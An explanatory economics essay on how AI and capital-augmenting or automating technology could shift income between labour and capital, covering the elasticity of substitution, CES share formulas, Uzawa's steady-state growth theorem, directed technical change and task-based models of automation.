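# Capital-augmenting AI, the labour share and the concentration of power

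## Labour's share, capital's share and how technology moves them

The labour share is the fraction of a country's income that people receive for their work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital. Capital here means everything productive besides labour that people can accumulate, such as machines, buildings, software, chips and robots. Over the past two centuries the industrial countries grew many times richer while the split stayed roughly constant, and economists built their standard theories of growth around that fact (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*). Artificial intelligence could change this split. If AI makes machines several times more productive, the income from the extra output might go mostly to the people who own the data centres and robots, or mostly to workers, whose time becomes more valuable when each of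 them has more good equipment to work with.

In the third quarter of 2026, workers in the United States received 52.7 per cent of output as compensation (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The peak was 66.2 per cent, which *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) dates to the end of 1960. The series covers businesses outside farming, about three quarters of the economy, and counts employers' contributions to benefit plans as compensation along with wages. The other 47.3 per cent is the capital share only in a broad sense, because it includes interest, rent, the money that replaces worn-out equipment, and the profits that some firms earn because they face little competition.

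The split of income may matter for power as well as living standards. Money pays for campaigns, lobbying and newspapers, so concentrated income can give a few people a larger say in government. Workers also have influence that does not depend on their wealth, because employers need their labour, and governments need their taxes and sometimes their military service. If machines did most of the work, that influence might shrink. Neither effect follows from the labour share alone, because both depend on who owns the capital and on how a particular state gets its revenue and soldiers. But the split is the natural place to start, and economists analyse it with fairly little mathematics.

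### What workers and machines earn

A production function is a rule that gives the total output Y that an economy can make from its capital K and its labour L:

Y = F(K, L)

Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. A second bakery with as many ovens and bakers as the first should bake as much bread again. Doubling only the ovens would add much less bread, since the same bakers would have to tend them all.

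The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more hour of work, with capital held fixed, and the marginal product of capital is the extra output from one more unit of capital, with labour held fixed. In a competitive market, each input earns its marginal product. If a baker adds 30 dollars of bread an hour and her employer pays her 20, a rival bakery can gain by offering her 25, and bidding continues until her wage is near 30. If her employer pays her 40, he loses money on every hour she works and will let her go. Competition sets the rent on an oven in the same way.

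With constant returns, paying labour and capital their marginal products uses up the whole output. If both inputs rise by one per cent, output also rises by one per cent. That extra output equals the extra capital times its marginal product plus the extra labour times its marginal product. Multiplying by a hundred shows that total output equals all the capital times its marginal product plus all the labour times its marginal product. For example, suppose an economy has 100 workers and 50 machines, and one more worker would add 6 units of output while one more machine would add 8. The workers earn 600 units, the owners of the machines earn 400, output is 1,000 and the labour share is 60 per cent.

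Real markets fit this picture only roughly. An employer with few local rivals can pay workers less than their marginal product, and a firm with no close competitor can charge more than its costs. In both cases, the owners keep the difference. Trammell and Korinek also assume that everyone who wants a job has one. They consider this harmless for an economy like the United States over the past century, but warn that mass unemployment may need separate treatment if wages fall far.

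### Better machines and better workers

Technology enters through two multipliers, one on each input:

Y = F(A_K K, A_L L)

A rise in A_K is capital-augmenting change, which affects output as if there were more capital. For example, a chip that does twice the calculations is as good as two old chips. A rise in A_L is labour-augmenting change, which affects output as if there were more workers. If software lets an accountant close two sets of books in the time one used to take, she does the work of two accountants. The products A_K K and A_L L are called "effective" capital and "effective" labour.

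The symbol A has different meanings in the literature. Trammell and Korinek write A for the multiplier on capital and B for the multiplier on labour. Acemoglu (2011), in *Directed Technological Change*, writes labour-augmenting change as F(AL, H), where A multiplies labour and H is capital. A reader who carries a result from one text to the other without checking the notation will get it backwards.

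The names are also easy to misread. "Capital-augmenting" describes where the multiplier sits in the equation, not whether capital's owners get the gains. Much of the confusion about AI and income starts with this misreading. Uzawa's theorem can be misread in the same way. It is a 1961 result about which multiplier can drive steady long-run growth, not a forecast about AI.

At face value, AI raises A_K because it makes computers and machines more productive, and Trammell and Korinek begin with that case. But when a machine takes over a task that people used to do, the change is hard to describe as an increase in the quantity of either input. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue in *Modeling Automation* that models with only the two multipliers miss what is distinctive about automation. The multipliers are still the right place to begin, because they show how much depends on one other number.

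### Hammers and hands

That number measures how easily capital can stand in for labour. Trammell explains it with hammers and hands in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. A carpenter with two hands gets a lot from the first hammer and perhaps something from the second, but the third is nearly useless. When hammers are plentiful, a hammer is worth little and a pair of hands is worth a great deal. If hammers could swing themselves, the thousandth would be about as useful as the first, and the owner of a thousand would not need the carpenter.

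The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. It is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour that firms use when the relative price of the two changes by one per cent. If machines become one per cent cheaper relative to workers, firms use half a per cent more machinery per worker when σ is 0.5, and two per cent more when σ is 2. When σ is 0, they do not change the mix, just as people buy left and right shoes in pairs whatever each costs. When σ is infinite, machines and workers are interchangeable, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

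Capital and labour are gross complements when σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is below 1, and gross substitutes when it is above 1. The dividing line is 1 because spending is price times quantity. If machines become one per cent cheaper and firms use only half a per cent more of them, firms spend less on machines relative to wages than before. If firms use two per cent more, they spend more.

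Household budgets follow the same arithmetic. Trammell and Korinek point out that people spent a large share of their income on food when it was scarce, and that as food became plentiful, its price fell so far that this share shrank. Factory goods easily replaced handmade goods, so people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods as output grew. As AI services become plentiful, they could take up a smaller share of income, as food did, or a larger one, as factory goods did.

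Machines replace workers in some jobs and complement them in others. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) contrasts self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, with autopilots, which work alongside pilots. For the economy as a whole, most estimates so far put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below 1.

### The formula for the shares

To turn this into a formula, economists often use a production function in which σ is the same whatever the mix of inputs. This is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function:

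Y = [(A_K K)^ρ + (A_L L)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The exponent ρ is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. Working out the marginal product of capital, multiplying by K and dividing by Y gives a capital share of (A_K K / Y)^ρ. The labour share is (A_L L / Y)^ρ by the same steps. Divide the capital share by the labour share, and Y cancels:

capital share / labour share = (A_K K / A_L L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

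The right-hand side contains the ratio of effective capital to effective labour, raised to a power whose sign depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the power is positive and more effective capital raises capital's share. If σ is below 1, the power is negative and more effective capital lowers it. At σ = 1 the power is zero, so the ratio has no influence, and the function takes the Cobb-Douglas form, in which the two shares are fixed. The original Solow growth model, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe it, used that form, so it could not account for the fall in labour shares across the advanced economies since the 1980s.

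Better machines can reduce the share of income that goes to their owners. Acemoglu (2017), in *Economic Growth Lecture 12*, explains that when two inputs are gross complements, making one more productive raises demand for the other by more than demand for the improved one. Better machines need workers to run them, so labour becomes the scarce input and its price rises. Trammell illustrates this with a desert whose few oases belong to a small group. Each owner gains by digging another well, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises and their combined income goes down.

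The oasis is a fairly extreme case. In the CES function, extra capital lowers capital owners' total income only when σ is below the labour share. When σ is between the labour share and 1, the owners' income still grows, but more slowly than everyone else's.

The table shows what happens when A_K doubles in an economy that starts with a labour share of 60 per cent, with the number of workers and the stock of machines unchanged.

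| σ | Output | Labour share | Pay per worker | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +25% | 60% → 75% | +56% | −22% |
| 1 | +32% | 60% → 60% | +32% | +32% |
| 2 | +36% | 60% → 51% | +17% | +65% |

Output rises by similar amounts in the three rows, but its division between labour and capital differs. If A_K kept rising with σ at 0.5, output in this economy could never grow by more than two thirds, because labour would limit it, and the labour share would approach 100 per cent. Trammell and Korinek conclude more generally that with σ below 1, capital-augmenting progress taken to its limit gives workers all the income, which is the opposite of both the recent trend and what most people expect from AI.

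A_K and K appear in the formula only as a product, so ten times as many robots have the same effect on the shares as robots that are ten times as good. A_L is on the other side of the ratio, so when σ is below 1, *labour*-augmenting progress reduces the labour share.

The main weakness here is the assumption that σ stays constant. Trammell and Korinek note that it may change as capital becomes more abundant relative to labour, or over time. AI might itself raise σ by making machines better substitutes for people, and this would matter far more than any rise in A_K. If σ rose from 0.5 to 2, further improvements in machines would lower the labour share instead of raising it.

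### Shares, wages and the distance between rich and poor

A falling labour share is often taken as proof that workers are getting poorer, or that society is becoming more unequal. Neither follows.

Wages can rise while the labour share falls, because total output can grow. In the last row of the table, the labour share drops by nine points while pay goes up by 17 per cent. If A_K rises a hundredfold in the same economy, the labour share falls to 13 per cent, but output is 21 times as large and pay is 4.6 times as high. Trammell and Korinek show that more effective capital always raises the wage when there are only two inputs and σ is finite. Acemoglu and Restrepo likewise find that capital-augmenting technology never reduces the demand for labour. But if machines are perfect substitutes for people, adding more of them leaves the wage unchanged, and if a third input such as land is scarce,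 wages can fall.

Recent American figures show the same divergence on a small scale, with pay rising while the labour share fell. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, when the labour share reached its record low, hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation and output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent. The reverse can happen in a slump, when profits may fall faster than pay, so the labour share rises while workers earn less.

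The labour and capital shares do not measure inequality between people, because they describe types of income and one person can receive both. A chief executive's salary counts towards the labour share just as a cleaner's does, so an economy in which all income came from work could still be very unequal. An economy with a capital share of 90 per cent could be very equal if every citizen owned an equal slice of all the machines. Trammell and Korinek deal only with average wages and the overall labour share, not with differences among workers. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) connect technology to the distribution of income and wealth among people. Over the forty years before they wrote, incomes in the lower half of the American distribution stagnated, incomes at the top rose sharply, the labour share fell and wealth became more concentrated. They treat automation as a possible common cause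 of these trends.

The capital share strongly affects income inequality only when the share is large and ownership of capital is concentrated. Trammell observes that two private firms grow 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, which adds almost nothing to income inequality because carrots account for such a tiny part of national income. Capital has historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of national income in the developed world, and its ownership is far more unequal than income. A rise in the capital share would therefore probably widen the gap between rich and poor unless ownership spread at the same time. Trammell adds that very concentrated ownership of capital would bring a worrying concentration of political and military power even if the capital share were low.

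## What Uzawa's theorem proves and what it does not predict

Uzawa's theorem does not predict whether the capital share will rise. It came out of efforts to explain steady growth in the past. *Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa* (Grossman, Helpman and colleagues, 2017) reports that output per person in the United States has grown by about two per cent a year for nearly 150 years, that the ratio of capital to output has barely changed, and that the income shares were very stable from 1945 until about 2000. By around 1960, economists wanted to know what sort of technical change could sustain "balanced growth", in which output, capital and consumption all grow at constant rates. In 1961 Hirofumi Uzawa showed that it must be possible to write such technical change as purely labour-augmenting, with A_L rising and A_K constant.

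The theorem is about the two-factor growth model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published separately in 1956, so "Uzawa two-factor framework" is a loose label for that model. Uzawa also built a two-sector model, in which one industry makes consumption goods, another makes machines, and both use capital and labour. *Two-Sector Growth*, a page on the History of Economic Thought website, explains that Uzawa's main concern there was whether such an economy settles into steady growth, and that his answer depends on which industry uses more capital per worker. The two-sector model has no bearing on which multiplier drives growth.

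### The proof

Jones and Scrimgeour (2004), in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*, could not find a clear statement and proof of the theorem, even in Uzawa's article, which deals mainly with a related question about neutral inventions. Schlicht (2006), in *A Variant of Uzawa's Theorem*, then found a proof about a page long. Jones and Scrimgeour (2008) adopted it in *A New Proof of Uzawa's Steady-State Growth Theorem*, the published version of their 2004 note.

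The proof needs few assumptions. Production has constant returns to scale at every date, though technology may change the production function over time in any way. People either consume output or add it to the capital stock, and a constant fraction δ of the stock wears out each year. The number of workers grows at a constant rate n. The theorem applies when output, capital and consumption also grow at constant rates.

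The first step is to show that capital must grow at the same rate as output. If capital grows at the rate g_K, each year's investment has to replace what wears out and add the growth on top, so

(g_K + δ) K = Y − C

The left side grows at the constant rate g_K. The right side is output minus consumption, each of which grows at a constant rate. Their difference can grow at a constant rate only if they grow at the same rate, so all three rates must be equal.

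Suppose an economy has output of 100 and capital of 300, and five per cent of the capital wears out each year. For capital to grow by two per cent, investment must be 21. If capital instead grew by three per cent a year while output grew by two, investment would start at 24 and would exceed output in less than 150 years. If capital grew more slowly than output, investment's share of output would shrink towards zero. Consumption would then grow faster than output at first and slow down later, so its growth rate would not be constant.

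The second step uses constant returns. Take the economy from the previous section, in which 100 workers and 50 machines make 1,000 units. Seventy years later it has 200 workers and 200 machines and makes 4,000 units. Output and capital have both quadrupled, as the first step requires, while the workforce has only doubled. With the original technology, four times as much of everything would make four times the output, so 200 machines and 400 workers would make 4,000 units. The economy manages it with 200 workers. Each worker therefore counts as two of the original workers, and each machine counts as one of the original machines. The same reasoning works at every date, and if output grows at the rate g,

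Y = F₀(K, A_L L), with A_L growing at the rate g − n

where F₀ is the production function of the starting year. No multiplier on capital is needed, because capital has already grown as fast as output through saving. Labour has not, so the multiplier on labour has to make up the difference.

### What the proof leaves out

Those two steps do not involve wages, rents or profits, so they cannot show how income is divided. Schlicht designed his version to avoid any assumption about how much people save or what each input earns. The 2004 proof by Jones and Scrimgeour does use the income shares, but it takes constant shares as a premise. Their summary of the intuition is that technical change must be labour-augmenting to keep the capital share constant. Because the proof assumes constant shares, it does not show that the capital share *will* stay constant.

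Balanced growth in Schlicht's sense is even compatible with a large shift of income towards capital. Suppose output follows the Cobb-Douglas function Y = K^a (A_L L)^(1−a), where the exponent a is the capital share, and capital always equals effective labour (K = A_L L). Output then equals K whatever the value of a. New technology could therefore raise the capital share from 30 to 80 per cent over a century while output, capital and consumption kept growing at the same constant rate, and Uzawa's theorem would hold throughout.

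Casey and Horii (2023) warn in *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem* that Uzawa's formula reproduces output along one particular growth path and contains no information about what would happen if the inputs moved even slightly off it. They prove that its marginal products, and so the wages and rents calculated from it, match the true ones if the shares are constant to begin with. In the Cobb-Douglas example, the formula gives the right output every year but a capital share stuck at 30 per cent.

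The theorem also shows only that economists can write technical change as labour-augmenting if growth is balanced. It does not imply that growth will be balanced in an economy with advanced AI, and Trammell and Korinek caution that near-constant growth is a pattern of particular countries in a particular period, which transformative AI might end. Schlicht thought balanced growth improbable even without AI, because it requires technical change to take this special form. He recalls that many theorists, himself included, gave up on the old growth theory around 1970 because they thought its foundations too shaky.

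The theorem therefore supports neither the pessimistic argument that capital's owners must collect the returns from AI because it improves machines, nor the optimistic argument that workers are safe because long-run progress is labour-augmenting. Even careful surveys cite it loosely. For example, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write that only labour-augmenting change allows balanced growth under a Cobb-Douglas function, which is the one case in which the restriction does not bind.

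### When machines keep improving

Grossman and colleagues state as a corollary of the theorem that, if the level of schooling does not change, balanced growth with constant shares can exist only if σ = 1 or there is no capital-augmenting change. With constant schooling, an economy in which A_K rises steadily can therefore have such growth only if σ = 1.

Output grows at the average of the growth rates of effective capital and effective labour, weighted by their income shares. On a balanced path, the capital stock grows as fast as output. If A_K also rises, effective capital grows faster than output, so effective labour must grow more slowly than output. The ratio of effective capital to effective labour then keeps rising. By the share formula, this changes the income shares unless σ = 1.

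When σ = 1, capital-augmenting progress can be rewritten as labour-augmenting progress. With a capital share of 40 per cent, doubling A_K raises output by as much as raising A_L by 59 per cent, so a steady rise in one is equivalent to a steady rise in the other. For any other σ, the two kinds of progress differ and the shares drift, though the drift can be slow. If the capital share starts at 40 per cent and effective capital outgrows effective labour by two per cent a year, the capital share after 35 years is about 25 per cent with σ = 0.5 and about 49 per cent with σ = 2.

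If the drift continues for long enough with σ below 1, the labour share approaches 100 per cent, and Trammell and Korinek add that output growth falls to the growth rate of the slowest-growing input. With σ above 1, capital's share approaches 100 per cent, and capital accumulation can keep output growing without further technical progress.

### A tenfold rise in effective capital

AI might cause a century's worth of this drift in a much shorter time, so a single large change is a useful example. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which 40 goes to capital and 60 to labour. Effective capital then rises tenfold, through better machines, more machines or both, while effective labour stays the same.

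In the share formula, the ratio of the capital share to the labour share is proportional to effective capital raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. The ratio starts at 40/60, or 0.67. With σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so a tenfold rise in effective capital divides the ratio by ten, to 0.067, and the capital share falls to about 6 per cent. With σ = 2 the exponent is one half, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, to 2.1, and the capital share rises to about 68 per cent.

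| σ | Total income | Workers' income | Capital owners' income | Capital share | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% | – |
| 0.5 | 156 | 146 | 10 | 6% | 2.4 times as high |
| 1 | 251 | 151 | 100 | 40% | 2.5 times as high |
| 2 | 348 | 112 | 236 | 68% | 1.9 times as high |
| Perfect substitutes | 460 | 60 | 400 | 87% | unchanged |

The same improvement in machines cuts the owners' income by three quarters in one row and multiplies it by ten in another. All four rows describe an economy with two inputs, constant returns and purely capital-augmenting change, so we need evidence about σ to choose between them.

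Workers get 94 per cent of income when σ is 0.5 and 60 per cent when it is 1, but they earn slightly more when it is 1 because output is much larger. Their pay peaks at about 2.6 times the old level when σ is around 0.75. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove a related result for competitive economies with constant returns. For any given ratio of capital to labour, there is a labour share at which wages are highest. If the actual share is above that level, automation can both lower it and raise wages. Below that level, a further fall in the share goes with lower wages.

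In no row does pay fall, which is the general rule with two inputs, competitive markets and constant returns, as Acemoglu (2024) also finds.

The example also holds effective labour constant, and this assumption matters as much as the value of σ. If AI raised A_L tenfold as well, the ratio of effective capital to effective labour would not change. The capital share would stay at 40 per cent in every row, and output, pay and the owners' income would all be ten times as high.

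### Why firms would aim innovation at labour

Uzawa's theorem identifies the kind of progress that balanced growth needs, but it does not explain why inventors would supply it. In 1932 the British economist John Hicks offered one explanation, that people invent ways to use less of an input when it becomes relatively expensive. Wages have risen for two centuries while interest rates have not, so by his argument firms would look for ways to save labour. In the 1960s several economists built models of this idea, but critics objected that the models did not explain who did the research or who paid for it.

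Acemoglu (2003) added the missing firms in *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change*. In his model, some goods are made with labour and others with capital. An inventor who designs a new good gets a permanent patent and sells the good at a markup over cost. If there are n labour-made goods and the wage bill is wL, each accounts for wL/n of the wage bill and earns a profit proportional to that amount. Likewise, each of the m capital-made goods earns a profit proportional to rK/m, where rK is total capital income.

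Researchers also build on earlier work, so the number of new labour-made goods each researcher invents is proportional to the number that already exist, n. The profit on each is proportional to wL/n, so n cancels and the return to research on labour-made goods is proportional to the whole wage bill, wL. Likewise, the return to research on capital-made goods is proportional to the whole income of capital. A larger income for either factor therefore attracts more inventors to the goods it makes.

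If σ is below 1, this pull stabilises the shares. When capital's share is unusually high, research on capital becomes more profitable and A_K rises, which reduces capital's share because capital and labour are gross complements. This continues until the shares return to the level where both kinds of research are equally profitable. Researchers who work on capital then do just enough to replace designs that become obsolete, so A_K stays constant and all net progress goes into A_L. This happens because people can accumulate capital by saving but cannot accumulate labour. Effective capital grows even when A_K is constant, and only innovation can make effective labour keep up.

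In the working-paper version, Acemoglu (2000) gives the example of a tax on capital income, which reduces the labour share in the short run and increases it later. The tax discourages saving and makes capital scarcer, which raises capital's share when σ is below 1. The higher share then draws research towards capital, which pushes capital's share down again.

With σ above 1 the mechanism reverses. A high capital share attracts research on capital, which raises the capital share further, and the economy moves away from balanced growth even if it starts very close to that path. Acemoglu finds two possible outcomes. In one, all technical change is capital-augmenting and consumption grows faster than exponentially. In the other, all technical change is labour-augmenting and consumption grows faster than the capital stock. The result that the market steers innovation to protect labour's share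 therefore depends on σ. If AI raised σ above 1, the incentives that had kept the shares stable would start to push them apart.

Acemoglu's model has weak points even when σ is below 1. It assumes that knowledge about labour-made goods helps only research on those goods, and likewise for capital-made goods. Acemoglu notes that under other assumptions about research, a balanced path typically does not exist. Schlicht objects that theories of this kind need the menu of possible inventions to stay the same for decades or centuries, which he finds less believable than assuming labour-augmenting progress directly. Real inventions are also hard to classify as labour- or capital-augmenting. Acemoglu put the Bessemer process for making steel on the capital side because it cut the cost of inputs other than labour, and electricity and computers on the labour side because they gave people new tasks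 and new goods to make. On that view, neither a better computer nor AI necessarily raises A_K.

*A Generalized Steady-State Growth Theorem* (Irmen, 2013) extends Uzawa's result to economies that spend part of their output on research. Output net of this spending still has constant returns in capital and labour, so the theorem applies to it. This explains why progress is labour-augmenting in the long run in several models, even though firms in them could have chosen to improve capital.

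### Attempts to relax the theorem

Acemoglu's account implies that A_K stops rising in the long run, but American data do not fit this. Grossman and colleagues report that the quality-adjusted price of equipment fell by 3.8 per cent a year relative to consumer goods between 1947 and 2013. A steady fall in the price of machines has the same effect as a steady rise in A_K, because each unit of forgone consumption buys more machinery. Most estimates of σ are below 1, so the labour share should have risen steadily over those decades, but it did not.

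One possible explanation is education. Grossman and colleagues' solution needs capital to raise the value of schooling by proportionally more than it raises the value of unskilled work. Better machines then push the capital share down, because σ is below 1, but they also make schooling more worthwhile. As people become more educated, firms want more machines for them to use, which pushes the capital share back up. If the two effects cancel, the shares stay constant while machines improve for ever. Grossman and colleagues also prove that the theorem's restriction returns unchanged if schooling only adds to a stock of skill, so simply counting better-educated workers as more labour does not help.

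The economists acknowledge that the cancellation has to be exact, which is a knife-edge condition, and point out that every model of balanced growth has one somewhere. In the simplest version of their model, each person divides life between school and work, and the fraction spent at work has to keep shrinking at a constant rate. Years of schooling rose through most of the twentieth century, so the model may describe that period well, but it is hard to see the rise lasting indefinitely. In a follow-up, *Endogenous Education and Long-Run Factor Shares*, Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2020) find that on this kind of balanced growth path the capital share is lower when technology improves faster. In that model, labour's share falls if progress slows and would rise if machines kept improving at a faster rate.

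Casey and Horii take a different route and add a third input. Land, energy and other natural resources receive about eight or nine per cent of American income, and they are neither labour nor something people can accumulate by saving. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between capital and one of these inputs, X, is exactly 1. Capital and X then combine into a Cobb-Douglas bundle, and the bundle works alongside labour:

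Y = F((A_K K)^α (A_X X)^(1−α), A_L L)

Here A_X is a multiplier on the third input, and α is capital's weight in the bundle. For balanced growth, the bundle has to grow as fast as output. The supply of land hardly grows, so unless A_X rises quickly, effective capital must grow faster than output. With a fixed input such as land, balanced growth therefore requires steady capital-augmenting change, even if the elasticity between capital and labour is well below 1. In the two-factor model, the same kind of change breaks balanced growth.

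The approach depends on that elasticity of 1, and the evidence for it is suggestive at best. Casey and Horii cite a survey of studies that puts the elasticity between capital and energy close to 1 in North America and around 0.8 in Europe. Most of the evidence on land covers only housing. Casey and Horii say more research is needed.

Casey and Horii's version also changes what a rise in A_K means for workers. In the two-factor model with σ below 1, any improvement in capital raises the labour share. With the third input, A_K must rise at a certain pace just to keep the shares constant, and the labour share changes only when A_K grows faster or slower than that. They fit the model to American data from 1960 to 2020 and find that such departures from trend explain changes in the labour share up to 2000 but not its fall since then, so something other than the speed at which capital goods improved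 must have caused that fall.

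## How automation differs from better machines

When a farm replaces an old combine harvester with a faster one, its machines do the same work better. When it buys its first combine, it also stops paying people to thresh grain by hand. In the two-factor formula, both purchases count as a rise in effective capital, which raises the labour share if σ is below 1. That conclusion is odd for the first combine, because it replaces the threshers' labour. Many economists think AI resembles the first combine more than the faster one, so they would rather study which work passes from people to machines than debate A_K.

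### Who does which task

Task models treat production as a list of tasks, such as tilling, planting and threshing. Joseph Zeira proposed an early one in 1998. Acemoglu and Restrepo developed the idea, as did Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Output requires all the tasks, and a firm assigns each one to capital or labour, whichever is cheaper.

Firms automate a task when a machine can do it for less than a worker, so people still do some tasks that machines could do. If a clerk earns 30 dollars an hour and processes ten invoices an hour, each invoice costs 3 dollars. Software would take over the task at 50 cents per invoice but not at 4 dollars, even if it made fewer mistakes than the clerk. In June 2026, Fortune reported an Nvidia executive's view that AI was still more expensive than human workers.

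AI also has costs that do not depend on how much a firm uses it, such as training a model for a particular task. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, add these fixed costs to a task model, so the cheaper choice depends on the size of the job. If training costs 100,000 dollars and each invoice costs 50 cents after that, the software is cheaper than the clerk only in a firm with more than 40,000 invoices. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) question whether firms decide task by task at all. When AI carries out several neighbouring steps in a row, the usual rule of giving each step to whoever has the comparative advantage can fail, because handing work back and forth adds costs.

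In these models, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a single task. Across tasks they can be strong complements. For example, grain threshed by a machine is of little use until someone takes it to the mill. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that the usual two-factor function, with a single elasticity of substitution σ, allows only substitution or only complementarity, while a task model allows both.

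### When machines take over one more task in ten

Economists distinguish three effects of automation on workers. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks, which reduces the share of spending that goes to wages. The productivity effect comes from lower costs, which make goods cheaper. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that employment can grow if customers respond by buying much more, of the same product or of others. The new-task effect is the creation of work that nobody did before.

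Displacement and productivity are easiest to compare when every task takes an equal and fixed share of spending. Trammell and Korinek show that production then follows a Cobb-Douglas function, in which capital's exponent is the fraction of tasks that machines do. If machines do 40 tasks out of 100 and people do 60, the labour share is 60 per cent. If machines take over ten more, it falls to 50 per cent.

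The labour share fell because the division of tasks changed. Better machines could not have caused this fall, because as long as that division stays the same, σ in this economy is exactly 1 and changes in A_K or A_L don't affect the shares. The result does not require assuming that σ is above 1.

The average wage is the labour share times output per worker. The labour share is now five sixths of what it was, so the wage rises only if output rises by more than 20 per cent. Whether output rises that much depends on how much cheaper the machines are than people. The table assumes that the number of workers and the stock of machines stay the same, that everyone finds work in the remaining tasks, and that machines have the same advantage over people in every task they do.

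| Cost of a newly automated task, as a share of what workers cost before | Output | Labour share | Average pay | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +5% | 60% → 50% | −12% | +31% |
| 13% | +20% | 60% → 50% | unchanged | +50% |
| 10% | +23% | 60% → 50% | +3% | +54% |
| 1% | +55% | 60% → 50% | +29% | +94% |

In this case, machines that halve the cost of a task make workers poorer on average. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, which displaces people and adds little to output. If the owners invest their extra income in more machines, output and wages rise further, but the labour share stays at 50 per cent.

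The remaining human work can also become more valuable to customers. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and has more time to understand what a client wants and to test a strategy. This is the productivity effect within one job. How much this effect helps lawyers as a group depends on how much more legal advice people buy when the advice gets better and cheaper.

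New tasks can restore the labour share, but people need more of them than they lost to automation. After the switch, people and machines do 50 tasks each. If spending is spread evenly over the longer list, people would need 25 new tasks to bring the labour share back to 60 per cent, though they lost only ten. In the model of *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), new tasks raise wages if they need a lot of labour, but workers still lose ground if automation advances faster than the list of tasks grows. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, distinguishes labour-augmenting, capital-augmenting, automating, expertise-levelling and task-creating technology. It classes only task-creating technology as unambiguously good for workers, because that technology creates demand for new kinds of expertise.

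Jones and Tonetti are less sure that new tasks help. If output requires every task, each added task is another possible bottleneck and could reduce output. Their model keeps the list of tasks fixed and treats inventions as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, but the task is the same. This makes the model much simpler, though it leaves out the creation of new tasks, the effect that gives workers the most hope.

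### Why automation looks like better workers

Fixed spending shares are a special case, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. Call this elasticity ε, to keep it apart from σ, the elasticity between capital and labour. If ε is below 1, people spend relatively more on whichever tasks are scarce. Trammell and Korinek, following Aghion, Jones and Jones, show that the economy then still has a two-factor form. If machines do a fraction β of the tasks, and people and machines are otherwise equally good at all the tasks they do, the multipliers are

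A_K = (1/β)^(1/(1−ε)) and A_L = (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−ε))

When β rises, A_K falls and A_L rises, so automation counts as labour-augmenting and what economists call "capital-depleting". This happens because the same stock of machines is spread over more tasks, leaving less capital for each, while the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks and get more of each one done.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and the proportion of tasks done by machines rises from 50 to 60 per cent. A_L then rises by 56 per cent and A_K falls by 31 per cent. With the division of tasks fixed, σ equals ε, so the share formula applies both before and after the change. By that formula, a labour share that starts at 60 per cent falls to 40 per cent, even though an economist would correctly describe the change as labour-augmenting.

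The labour-augmenting progress that Uzawa's theorem requires for balanced growth can come from automation, despite its name. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. A_L then grows at a constant rate and A_K settles to a constant. Trammell and Korinek show that the economy approaches balanced growth with a stable, positive labour share, provided that people save enough to equip the newly automated tasks. If machines take over two per cent of the remaining tasks a year and ε is 0.5, A_L grows by four per cent a year. Trammell and Korinek mention the view that labour-augmenting progress has come from automation for centuries, in which case AI would continue an old trend. But this balanced growth requires that some tasks always remain for people.

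### Seventy years of American data

Jones and Tonetti ask whether a better computer raises A_K, or whether it raises A_L by effectively giving its user more hours in the day. Much of the literature uses A_K and measures it by the falling price of computing, whereas Acemoglu treated computers as raising A_L. In a task model, a better computer raises the productivity of capital in the tasks that computers already do. It doesn't make people better at the other tasks, but it can raise wages by making those tasks relatively scarce.

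Jones and Tonetti apply such a model to private business in the United States from 1950 to 2023. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by growth in capital and labour, averaged 1.2 per cent a year. They assume competitive markets, so the income shares, on average 35 per cent for capital and 65 per cent for labour, also measure how much each input contributes to output. A_L is then output per hour adjusted for changes in the labour share, and it grew by 2.3 per cent a year. A_K, which accounts for the rest of productivity growth, fell by 1.0 per cent a year.

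Taken at face value, the fall in A_K means that American capital got steadily worse during the decades that produced the microchip. The economist Alwyn Young had found the same pattern in 2025. A task model explains it easily. In such a model, A_K grows at the rate at which machines improve at their existing tasks, minus the effect of spreading them over new ones, so automation can lower A_K even when machines improve rapidly. Between 1987 and 2017, A_K also fell in retail trade and software, but it rose in agriculture and computer manufacturing, where machines improved fast enough to offset the spreading.

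To find out how fast machines improved at individual tasks, Jones and Tonetti needed the fraction of human tasks that machines take over each year, which official statistics don't include. They used Deep Research, an AI research tool from OpenAI, to estimate it. The tool listed at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, all of which existed in 1950 and could in principle be done by people, and then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at different dates. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

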